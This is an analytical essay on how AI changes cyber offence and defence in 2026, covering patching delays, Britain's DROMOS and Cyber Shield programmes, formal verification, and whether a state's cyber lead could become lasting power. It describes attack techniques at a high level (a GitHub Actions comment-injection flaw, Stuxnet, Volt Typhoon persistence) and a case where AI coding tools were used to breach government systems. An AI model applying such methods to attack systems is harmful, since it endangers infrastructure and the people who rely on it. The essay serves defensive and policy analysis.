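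Rapid7's press release *Nearly Two-Thirds of Vulnerabilities Exploited in Q2 2026 Required No User Interaction* (2026) contains one contrary sign, a rise of up to 40 percent in newly exploited flaws. But it also describes the change as a jump "from 8% to 40%", which would be a fivefold increase.

The second statement is about attacks, but lists of exploited flaws don't show how many attacks occurred. A flaw goes on VulnCheck's list once, whether attackers use it against one server or ten thousand. The NCSC found that frameworks such as Artex were using old weaknesses, so these frameworks could greatly increase the number of attacks without adding anything to the list. Break-ins with stolen passwords don't appear on it.

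AI-assisted attacks can also become more common while the total number of attacks stays the same. If there are 1,000 attacks every month and the number that use AI rises from 50 to 150, existing attackers may just have changed their tools.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. Evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw is published, and most of the known Artex control panels appeared after early October. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. If he is right, both statements could accurately describe the start of that rise.

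### Who gains from a shorter interval

A shorter interval helps attackers mainly because defenders are not installing fixes any faster. The median time to install a fix rose from 32 to 43 days in a year, according to Verizon figures in Tenable's *Edge infrastructure under siege*. An organisation that takes 43 days is exposed for 13 days if an exploit appears 30 days after the fix is released, and for 38 days if it appears five days after.

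Attackers who previously had to wait for someone else's exploit gain the most. A state loses part of its advantage as soon as a flaw it kept secret becomes public, but until now other skilled groups have usually been the first to catch up. North Korean hackers were using a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player by September 2017, months before its disclosure. Metrick and colleagues report that Russian military hackers were using it within eight days of disclosure, and criminals within about a month. If AI can write the exploit, criminals may also need only days.

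The same happened with a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025. At least two groups used it before the fix, and three more used it afterwards. A state that wants such a flaw to itself can therefore rely on almost nothing but the time before disclosure, and that time also shrinks as more people use AI to search for flaws.

But a short interval can strengthen a state that learns of flaws early. Suppose a government hears about a flaw 20 days before the fix. If its experts need 30 days to write an exploit, they finish ten days after the fix, and the government has no exclusive period in which to attack. If AI cuts the work to two days, the government has 18 days in which few others can attack. China's rule on reporting flaws to the industry ministry could provide this kind of notice. An American agency could also get it if a company shared its findings.

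States with long target lists can also use the days after a fix is released better than most criminals can. They can break into many networks before the owners install the fix, leave a hidden way back in and decide later which networks are worth exploring. Installing the fix does not remove an intruder already inside. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, espionage groups had been in victims' networks for a median of 122 days before anyone noticed, and some intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM had stayed for nearly 400 days.

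## What defenders gained and what slowed them

Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers, and some defenders got the best models first through programmes such as Project Glasswing. Britain is a good place to see how much this helps, because its government has published costs, results and some of the difficulties.

### Britain's three programmes

Project DROMOS uses frontier models to search the British government's software for flaws. It seems to have begun as a month of weekly hackathons, in which teams from nine government organisations scanned code the government had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. The worst could have let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run code remotely. Others were already known, and existing safeguards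 covered some of them.

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government patched the flaws from the hackathons. The Centre makes the narrower claim that departments dealt with all the critical weaknesses and prioritized serious ones that looked exploitable.

*AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that two pilots had produced 1,352 findings in 548 code repositories across 18 departments by December. The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws. It has not published how many were critical, so it is hard to tell from the total how much safer its systems are. DROMOS has probably not found everything. In November, *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code* (Lojo, 2026) reported that a researcher had found more than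 100 serious flaws in the government's code.

The other two programmes have money but no results yet.

| Programme | Function | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project DROMOS | Searches government code for flaws | Two pilots done, £24 million to expand | 1,352 findings, all critical ones repaired |
| NERV Centre, £70 million | Will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy | Planned | None yet |
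| Cyber Shield, first phase, £60 million | Will run AI agents inside organisations to detect and block attacks | In development | None yet |

NERV (the National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre) will build on the NCSC's existing scanning. For Cyber Shield, the NCSC will supply a platform and threat intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build the agents. "Red" agents will look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents will defend. Each system's owner will control both. Automated repair will come later, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. A critic quoted by IT Brief UK in July complained that Cyber Shield had no timeline or budget and that parts of it needed research nobody had done. The October budget addressed the lack of funding but not the missing research.

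The Coordination Centre concluded from the hackathons that, with a good set-up, many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well. The hackathons were not a controlled comparison, but the conclusion supports what Fort says about AISLE's scanner, and the Centre, unlike AISLE, does not sell one. A country with access to only the second-best models could therefore probably do most of this defensive work.

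A defending state would still need reliable access to some good model. The Trump administration for a time blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models, and Muncaster reports that Britain's AISI had resumed its tests by October. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) quotes a British minister as saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Secrecy is another difficulty. Government departments could give public code to a foreign AI company with little extra review, but the code behind their closed systems is more sensitive.

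### From a finding to a safe system

One flaw found at the hackathons was in a repository that supports an important government digital service. The repository used GitHub Actions, which runs jobs automatically in response to events such as a proposed code change. GitHub normally restricts jobs triggered by a stranger's proposal, but one of this repository's jobs started when anyone posted a specially structured comment on a proposal, so the restriction did not apply. The job copied text from the comment into its settings, and a later step ran that text as a command. An outsider could have used this to steal the repository's access tokens, approve changes to the code and perhaps take over the repository.

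Someone first has to confirm that a finding like this is real. One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous one's work, and a person then checked every line. One agent lowered a flaw's rating after discovering that a backup mechanism covered it. The Coordination Centre found that agents produce possible flaws far faster than people can check them. If a model reports 100 a week and the staff can check 40, they will have 600 unchecked reports after ten weeks. Computer Weekly quotes a practitioner who asked whether such findings get fixed or "simply disappear into the abyss".

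The next step is writing the fix. AI does this quickly but unreliably, as the review of patches from the AI Cyber Challenge tools found. A wrong patch may be worse than none if everyone then believes the problem is gone.

Then the owner has to test the fix, ideally on a copy of the live system. AI can write and run tests, but it can't easily build a copy of a twenty-year-old payroll system that nobody fully understands.

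How a fix reaches users depends on who controls the software. The department could repair the GitHub job once and protect everyone who relied on it, but a router maker has to get its fix to every customer. If the maker has stopped supporting the product, there may be no fix, and using AI to find the flaw has only revealed a permanent hole to attackers and defenders. Martin reports that Richard Horne of the NCSC blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including by organisations that keep unsupported products running.

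Installing patches is often the slowest step, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with technology. An AI agent can't help, for example, with a machine that its owner doesn't know about. The critic in IT Brief UK cites a government-commissioned study of critical infrastructure, which found that the routers and switches between office networks and industrial equipment routinely go unpatched because neither side's team thinks it is responsible for them.

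Faster discovery and repair may not improve safety much. Suppose it takes 5 days to confirm a flaw, 5 to write the fix, 10 to test it, 5 to distribute it and 25 to install it, for a total of 50. If AI cuts the first two steps to one day each, the system is still exposed for 42 days. Cutting installation to 5 days, without any AI, would reduce the total to 30.

Britain's government may have made that kind of improvement. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a central monitoring service had helped cut the average time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He did not say how much AI contributed, or whether the average covers the oldest systems. But the reduction is much larger than AI could achieve by speeding up the early steps alone, and it came while organisations in Verizon's figures were getting slower.

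### Record numbers of fixes

In May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that would address decades of "technical debt", meaning shortcuts and postponed repairs (NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*). By autumn, according to Horne, big technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most internet servers, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

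The kernel figure overstates the burden on defenders. The kernel's maintainers give a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, because it is hard to tell which bugs an attacker could use. Most machines use only a small part of the kernel's code, and one update can deliver many fixes. The number of updates, and how much testing each one needs, is therefore a better measure of the burden than the number of flaws.

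But updates do break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA in mid-November 2026 to the patching of flaws that AI had found, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026). Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple also had outages between 11 and 17 November, but the companies and the government said there was no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. The NSA's outage is a single case, but every organisation that has to install more fixes runs the same kind of risk.

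Whether to install a fix at once or test it first depends on which mistake would cost more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two weeks of testing reduces the chance of an outage from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but there is a 0.5 percent chance of a £1 million break-in during those two weeks.

| System | Extra outage cost if installed at once | Break-in cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
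| Office system, outage costs £200,000 | £1,800 | £5,000 | Install at once |
| Hospital system, outage costs £2 million | £18,000 | £5,000 | Test first |
| The same hospital, with attacks five times as likely | £18,000 | £25,000 | Install at once |

As attackers take less time to exploit flaws, even a cautious organisation may do better to install fixes with less testing. It will then have more outages, so AI-assisted attacks will harm it even if no attacker ever gets in.

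### Do defenders have the advantage?

The NCSC has published two quite different answers to this question. One, in its annual review released in November, is that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or run the systems, so they can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an attacker has to work with whatever is there. The review adds that defenders will need investment and discipline to realise it.

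Six weeks earlier, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had written that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". According to Martin, Chismon gave two reasons. Defenders lack the clear signal of success that a working exploit gives an attacker. They also act on live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. A person therefore has to approve each action and answer for it.

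If an AI agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts wastes ten, while a defender who lets the agent make 1,000 changes may get ten outages. This difference matters most for criminals, who can move on to another victim when an attempt fails. It matters less for a spy service that wants to stay hidden in one foreign ministry, because a single mistake can make it lose the target.

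The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the review describes what defenders could do and Chismon describes what they can safely do now. They are still in tension, because the review counts control over the system as an advantage, and that same control is why Chismon thinks defenders have to be careful, since a change that goes wrong harms the owner. Time alone won't remove this problem. Defenders would need easy ways to test a change beforehand and undo it afterwards.

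Chismon advises starting with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence. The NCSC suggests judging every other job by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Blocking one suspicious account for ten minutes is low-risk by most of these criteria, while rewriting a power company's firewall rules is high-risk. Cyber Shield will have to make these judgements from the start, because its first phase includes blocking attacks.

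So far, events fit Chismon's view better. Criminals were using Artex within weeks of its release, while Cyber Shield is still in development five months after the NCSC announced it. Chapman reports that in late November, officials took systems offline as a precaution after an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, possibly carried out with AI tools.

Better use of AI to find software flaws would not stop every attack. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began when attackers exploited public-facing applications or remote services, sent deceptive messages, or misused valid accounts. The last two methods may not require a software flaw.

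### Proofs that rule out a kind of flaw

Searching a program for flaws doesn't reveal how many remain. Formal verification tries to avoid this limit by proving mathematically that the program can't fail in a particular way.

When a function copies messages into a space of 400 bytes, a tester can try thousands of messages and still miss the one length that makes it write past the end. To verify the function, someone first states precisely that no possible message can make it write outside its 400 bytes, and then proves it. The proof must show that messages of up to 400 bytes fit and that the function rejects longer ones before copying anything. If the function doesn't check the length, the second part can't be proved, and the failed proof points to the flaw. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

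Machine-checked proofs suit AI very well because nobody has to trust the model's reasoning. The checker rejects a bad proof however convincing it looks. Chismon says defenders lack a clear signal of success. A proof also gives them something close to one, which ordinary tests of an AI-written patch do not.

The difficulty with formal verification has always been the labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. Counting libraries overstates the gain over seL4, because proving one security property is usually much less work than proving that a whole kernel meets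 its specification. Even so, proofs for so many libraries would have been a very large job for human specialists, and people in any country can benefit from using the proved versions.

The proofs leave a lot uncovered. One proof in Anthropic's announcement shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs with several threads running at once, which can interfere with each other. It also does not cover every way another program might use the library.

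A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to state. The GitHub job had no memory error. It ran a stranger's text as a command, just as it was written to do. A proof could have ruled that out only if someone had first specified that text from strangers must never run. Even when a system's code is perfect, an attacker can get in by guessing a password or sending a deceptive email.

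Finally, a proof applies to one version of a program. An organisation running an older version gets no protection until it installs the new one, and installation was already the slowest step.

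## Whether a cyber lead can be turned into lasting power

Most organisations install security fixes slowly, so a state with the best AI could probably get into many of a rival's systems. That access would be a decisive advantage only if the rival had to give way, and still had to after repairing its computers. People who think this could happen usually imagine the leader either launching a strike that leaves the rival unable to fight back or sabotaging the rival's AI projects so that it never catches up.

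### Disabling a rival in one strike

In March 2025, Mitre (2025) of RAND described a version of the first route to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre asked what the government would do if a laboratory's next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent. Mitre thought such AI might find and exploit flaws so well that a state could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyber means. Mitre presented this as a possibility to plan for, not a forecast.

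For such a strike to bring lasting power, five things would have to be true:

1. The attacker can get into nearly every system that matters, including those with no internet connection.
2. It can stay hidden in all of them until it strikes.
3. The attack works as intended on systems where the attacker could not rehearse it.
4. The victim cannot restore its systems before the attacker has gained something permanent, such as territory or a surrender.
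5. The victim cannot retaliate in some other way.

Better AI makes the first of these more likely, but the fifth is a separate problem. Mitre's strike removes only the cyber weapons of the enemy, which could still fire missiles. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) tries to address this problem. Nuclear deterrence works because enough weapons would survive a first strike to make retaliation nearly certain, and Pimpale argues that a large AI lead could make retaliation less certain.

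Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, also worries about attacks by AI agents on nuclear command systems. He told Breaking Defense (2025) that this risk should be near the top of the agenda in talks between nuclear states. He was warning of a disaster rather than describing a way to win. A government that thought it was losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them while it still could.

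A disabling strike also has to work almost everywhere. The table shows the chance of disabling every system in a group if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of disabling each system | Chance of disabling all 20 | Chance of disabling all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Real systems do not fail independently. If they all run the same software, one flaw might disable all of them, which is an attacker's best hope. But armed forces keep different kinds of weapons and communications partly to prevent such a shared failure, and one surviving missile submarine could destroy many cities.

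### Sabotaging a rival's AI

The second route is gradual, so the leader doesn't have to defeat anyone at once. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI development while building up a decisive economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. This assumes that the leader can damage its rivals' projects repeatedly, that each delay is long enough to matter, and that the rivals neither stop the sabotage nor go to war over it.

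Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang expect sabotage to have the opposite effect, helping the state that is behind to hold back the leader. They think a state that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence will fear for its survival, whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it. It may therefore threaten to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks that degrade the model's training and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

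MAIM also requires a lot of the weaker state, which must know how far the leader's project has got, be able to cripple it in time, and convince the leader that it would. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the AI race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both countries grow faster if they cooperate than if they sabotage each other, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. With invented payoffs, for example, each country might get 3 if neither sabotages and 2 if both do, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Sabotage then raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4 if its rival doesn't sabotage, and from 1 to 2 if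 its rival does.

This result depends on sabotage causing lasting harm. If the victim recovers quickly and then retaliates, a lone saboteur might get a payoff of only 2.5, and a state whose rival is holding back would do better to hold back too. Much therefore depends on how long sabotage delays a determined, well-funded programme, and the best public precedent is Stuxnet.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone probably carried Stuxnet in on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It used four zero-days in Windows to spread, then looked for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers and motor drives. If it didn't find them, it did no damage. At Natanz,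 it occasionally made the centrifuges spin too fast or slowed them almost to a stop, and hid the changes from the operators.

Stuxnet took five years to develop, according to forensic evidence that Lennart Maschmeyer cites in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). Its builders needed to know exactly how the target plant worked, and press reports say they tested the program on the same type of centrifuge that the plant used.

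International inspectors' records suggest that Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the start of 2010. That June, an antivirus company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet, which had spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident. Iran cleaned its computers, replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment only in 2015, in a negotiated agreement that followed years of economic sanctions.

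In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that cyber weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. Many people had taken Stuxnet as proof of nearly the opposite, that cyber weapons would transform conflict by letting weak states attack strong ones easily and anonymously. Lindsay argued that the difficulty of building these weapons makes attack harder and defence easier than people assume. He also argued that they are most attractive when deterrence is working. A state that feared open war with Iran, for example, had good reason to prefer secret sabotage.

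Lucas Kello, of Oxford University, thought that scholars like Lindsay were missing a real change, because cyber weapons allow serious harm that falls between war and peace. The two debated this in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Stuxnet took a lot of work, which supports Lindsay, but AI could weaken that part of his argument by doing much of the work. There is less reason to expect AI to change the political outcome, since Iran kept its nuclear programme after the attack.

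### Speed, damage and control

Maschmeyer has a more general explanation for why cyberattacks achieve less than expected. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, like placing a spy in a factory. It takes few resources because the attacker uses the victim's own systems, but it depends on secrecy, since a victim who notices the intruder can remove it and repair the flaw.

Attackers want to act quickly, cause a lot of damage and control what happens. Maschmeyer argues that more of one usually means less of the others. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are more likely to alert the victim. Causing more damage means getting into more systems or more sensitive ones, which also increases the risk of discovery. Attackers who want precise control have to prepare for longer and usually have to limit the damage. Stuxnet combined control with serious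 damage but was extremely slow.

Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine, where Russia's hackers knew the language, often knew the equipment and had years to practise. Four of those operations went as follows.

| Operation | Time from start to finish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Ukraine undid the damage within 20 hours, before it affected the election |
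| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Ukraine ended the disruption within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | The attack partly failed, and Ukraine ended the disruption within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | It permanently destroyed data but also hit many victims outside Ukraine |

Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of the first three as negligible. He also finds that cyber operations played no role in Russia's seizure of Crimea. The hackers spent a year longer on the second attack on the grid than on the first, but achieved less.

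Jason Healey (2022) objected that this low estimate of cyber operations' usefulness ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but replied that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If so, they are least effective for the important and urgent goals that a decisive advantage requires a state to achieve.

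Some of the slowness may come from how states organise their hackers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours, because it inherited the NSA's patient habits. If commanders have to wait weeks for permission, they gain little from an AI model that can finish the work overnight.

The trade-off also assumes that everything else stays the same. A better tool could improve speed, damage and control together, even if an attacker using it still had to choose between them. Maschmeyer allows for rare successes by hackers who are both exceptionally skilled and exceptionally lucky, and AI could make that level of skill common without removing the need for luck.

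### Viasat and Volt Typhoon

Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat is probably the closest a cyberattack has come to a successful first strike. It began about an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The hackers entered a management network through a misconfigured remote-access device, then sent commands that overwrote part of the memory in tens of thousands of customers' modems. The Ukrainian military used the service, so Russia cut one of the military's communication links at the time it chose.

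Recovery from the attack on Viasat's satellite network was slower than recovery from the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The attack also cut remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. But Ukraine's forces had other ways to communicate, and terminals for Starlink, a rival satellite service, began arriving within days. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, first described a huge loss of communications, then explained that the military had used satellites mainly as a backup. Russia failed to take Kyiv, so the attack did not decide the campaign, even though it was successful and well timed.

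China's Volt Typhoon hackers have been more patient. Microsoft reported in May 2023 that it had found them in infrastructure networks in the United States, including on Guam, an island with major American bases. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had been in some victims' networks for at least five years. It had got into communications, energy, transport and water organisations, typically by exploiting flaws in internet-facing network devices. It then used stolen accounts and the administrators' own tools to move through the networks and stay hidden. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its targets made little sense for ordinary spying. China denies involvement.

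The Volt Typhoon intrusions are the best evidence that a state can enter many important systems and wait, even without AI agents. It is much less clear whether China has gained any power from them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Americans at a meeting in Geneva took remarks by Chinese officials as an indirect admission of the intrusions and a warning about Taiwan. No public evidence links any change in American policy on Taiwan to the intrusions.

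The case also shows why it is hard to threaten someone with a hidden weapon. Washington can doubt a threat that names no target, but if China names a power company it can switch off, the company will search its network and remove the hackers. Missiles are easier to threaten with because a country can display them without making them useless.

### Which of these limits AI could lift

Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, thinks AI will greatly expand what cyber operations can achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that these operations have a poor record because attackers could not confidently predict their effects, complicated secrecy rules got in the way, and there were too few experts to run difficult attacks at scale. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts, which he considers the most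 important limit.

The cases suggest a longer list.

| Limit | Main cause | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | Too few experts | A great deal |
| Preparation time | Experts have to study each target | Much of the work, but a model cannot study plans it doesn't have |
| Secrecy | Every extra break-in is another chance of discovery | Little so far, since many AI-run attacks are noisy |
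| Uncertain effects | Attackers can't rehearse on the victim's live systems | Something, through better simulations |
| Recovery | Victims can repair, replace or disconnect equipment | Speeds up both attack and repair |
| Retaliation | Victims have missiles, sanctions and hackers of their own | Very little, unless AI also disables those |

Recovery is the limit most likely to change unexpectedly. An attacker with plenty of AI labour could strike again as soon as the victim repaired the damage. Each disruption in the table below lasts six hours, as in Ukraine in 2015, and the attacker starts preparing the next one when the last one ends.

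| Time to prepare the next attack | Share of time without power |
|---|---|
| 19 months | 0.04% |
| One week | 3.4% |
| One day | 20% |

A country that loses power a fifth of the time is in serious trouble, even if each outage is short. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The End of the Gray Zone* that AI-run campaigns could outpace recovery, making reversible damage strategically permanent. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, also see autonomous cyber weapons as a credible path to catastrophe.

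The calculation assumes that the second attack is as easy as the first. After the 2015 attack in Ukraine, engineers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand. A utility under constant attack could disconnect its remote controls, which would be expensive and inconvenient but would leave hackers with much less to attack. But many countries could not do this quickly, and some have got rid of the staff and manual equipment it requires.

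Industrial operators are also slow to fix known vulnerabilities. In a survey cited by IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), only 15 percent of organisations patched their industrial systems at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many feared the downtime. AI could ease the shortage of expertise, but a water company would still have to stop its pumps to install a patch.

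An attacker may not need to do permanent damage if it strikes at the right moment. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a wargame in which an AI agent playing China attacked the contractors who move the American military's supplies. While the American side defended them, the agent went after undefended logistics software and corrupted the data used to forecast demand and route cargo. A wargame can't show that this would work, but a few weeks of misdirected supplies could matter a great deal at the start of a war over Taiwan, even though the lasting gain would come from soldiers taking the island rather than from the cyberattack itself.

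Stolen information is different because the victim cannot recover it by repairing its systems. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management discovered in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months taking the security clearance files of millions of government employees and contractors (Just Security, 2026). Those files may help Chinese spies for decades. AI labour should make such thefts more common. According to IAPS and CSIS, a person using Claude Code and ChatGPT broke into nine Mexican government organisations in 2025 and 2026 and took hundreds of millions of records about citizens. Still, the United States has remained free to oppose China since 2015, so even a major theft gives the thief an advantage but not control over the victim.

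### Whether other fields will follow the same pattern

If rivals quickly match a state's lead in cyber operations and that lead wins few concessions, a lead in AI might have equally modest effects elsewhere. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives historical reasons to expect this. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers by spreading machine tools through its factories and training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Mitre described the disabling strike but also told the Senate that, in military history, states that can adopt a technology have tended to do better than those that invent it.

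*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a related argument. They expect AI's effects to arrive over decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. They also distinguish what a model can do from the power it has to change the world.

The cyber evidence supports this prediction for defenders but not for criminals. Defenders have adopted AI slowly, for roughly the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, but criminals took up Artex within weeks because they answer to no regulator and lose little when an attack fails. The prediction should therefore hold best for armies, hospitals and power companies, and worst for people who lose little from their mistakes.

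A lead may also be unusually hard to keep in cyber operations. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists low barriers to entry, easily copied capabilities, much lower costs than in other kinds of warfare, and short-lived superiority. Few of these apply to submarine warfare. If AI helped one navy design sensors that could reliably find submarines, rivals would need years to build their own, even with stolen plans. The leader would also need years to build and install the sensors, so its advantage would arrive later than one in cyber operations but probably last longer. The damage it could do would also be harder to undo, because a sunk submarine can't be restored within hours, as systems hit by a cyberattack sometimes can.

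Evidence from cyber operations is therefore a better guide to how fast AI models spread than to how long a lead in physical weapons would last. It is also of little use for judging AI that helps in many fields at once. A state that combined somewhat better hacking with better missiles, factories and intelligence analysis might gain more than one would expect from looking at each improvement separately.

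The harder objection is that leads so far have been too small to test the dominance view. At the recent pace of progress, a six-month lead lets a model handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as those its rival can handle. If AI took over AI research and the length of task a model can handle doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. Nobody has seen what a state could do with a lead that large. It could overcome limits of skill, and perhaps some limits of secrecy and uncertainty, since a much better model might be better at hiding and prediction. But it would not by itself give a state access to a disconnected machine or a submarine at sea.

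Governments may act on a belief in a lasting cyber lead long before anyone can test it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think an all-out race is dangerous partly because those racing expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that expects to lose everything may attack first, even if it is wrong about what it would lose. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry more resilient, much as each superpower in the Cold War protected its nuclear forces so that enough would survive a first strike. A country that can keep its data centres and electricity supply running through an attack gives rivals less reason to launch one, and has less reason to panic when a rival gets ahead.
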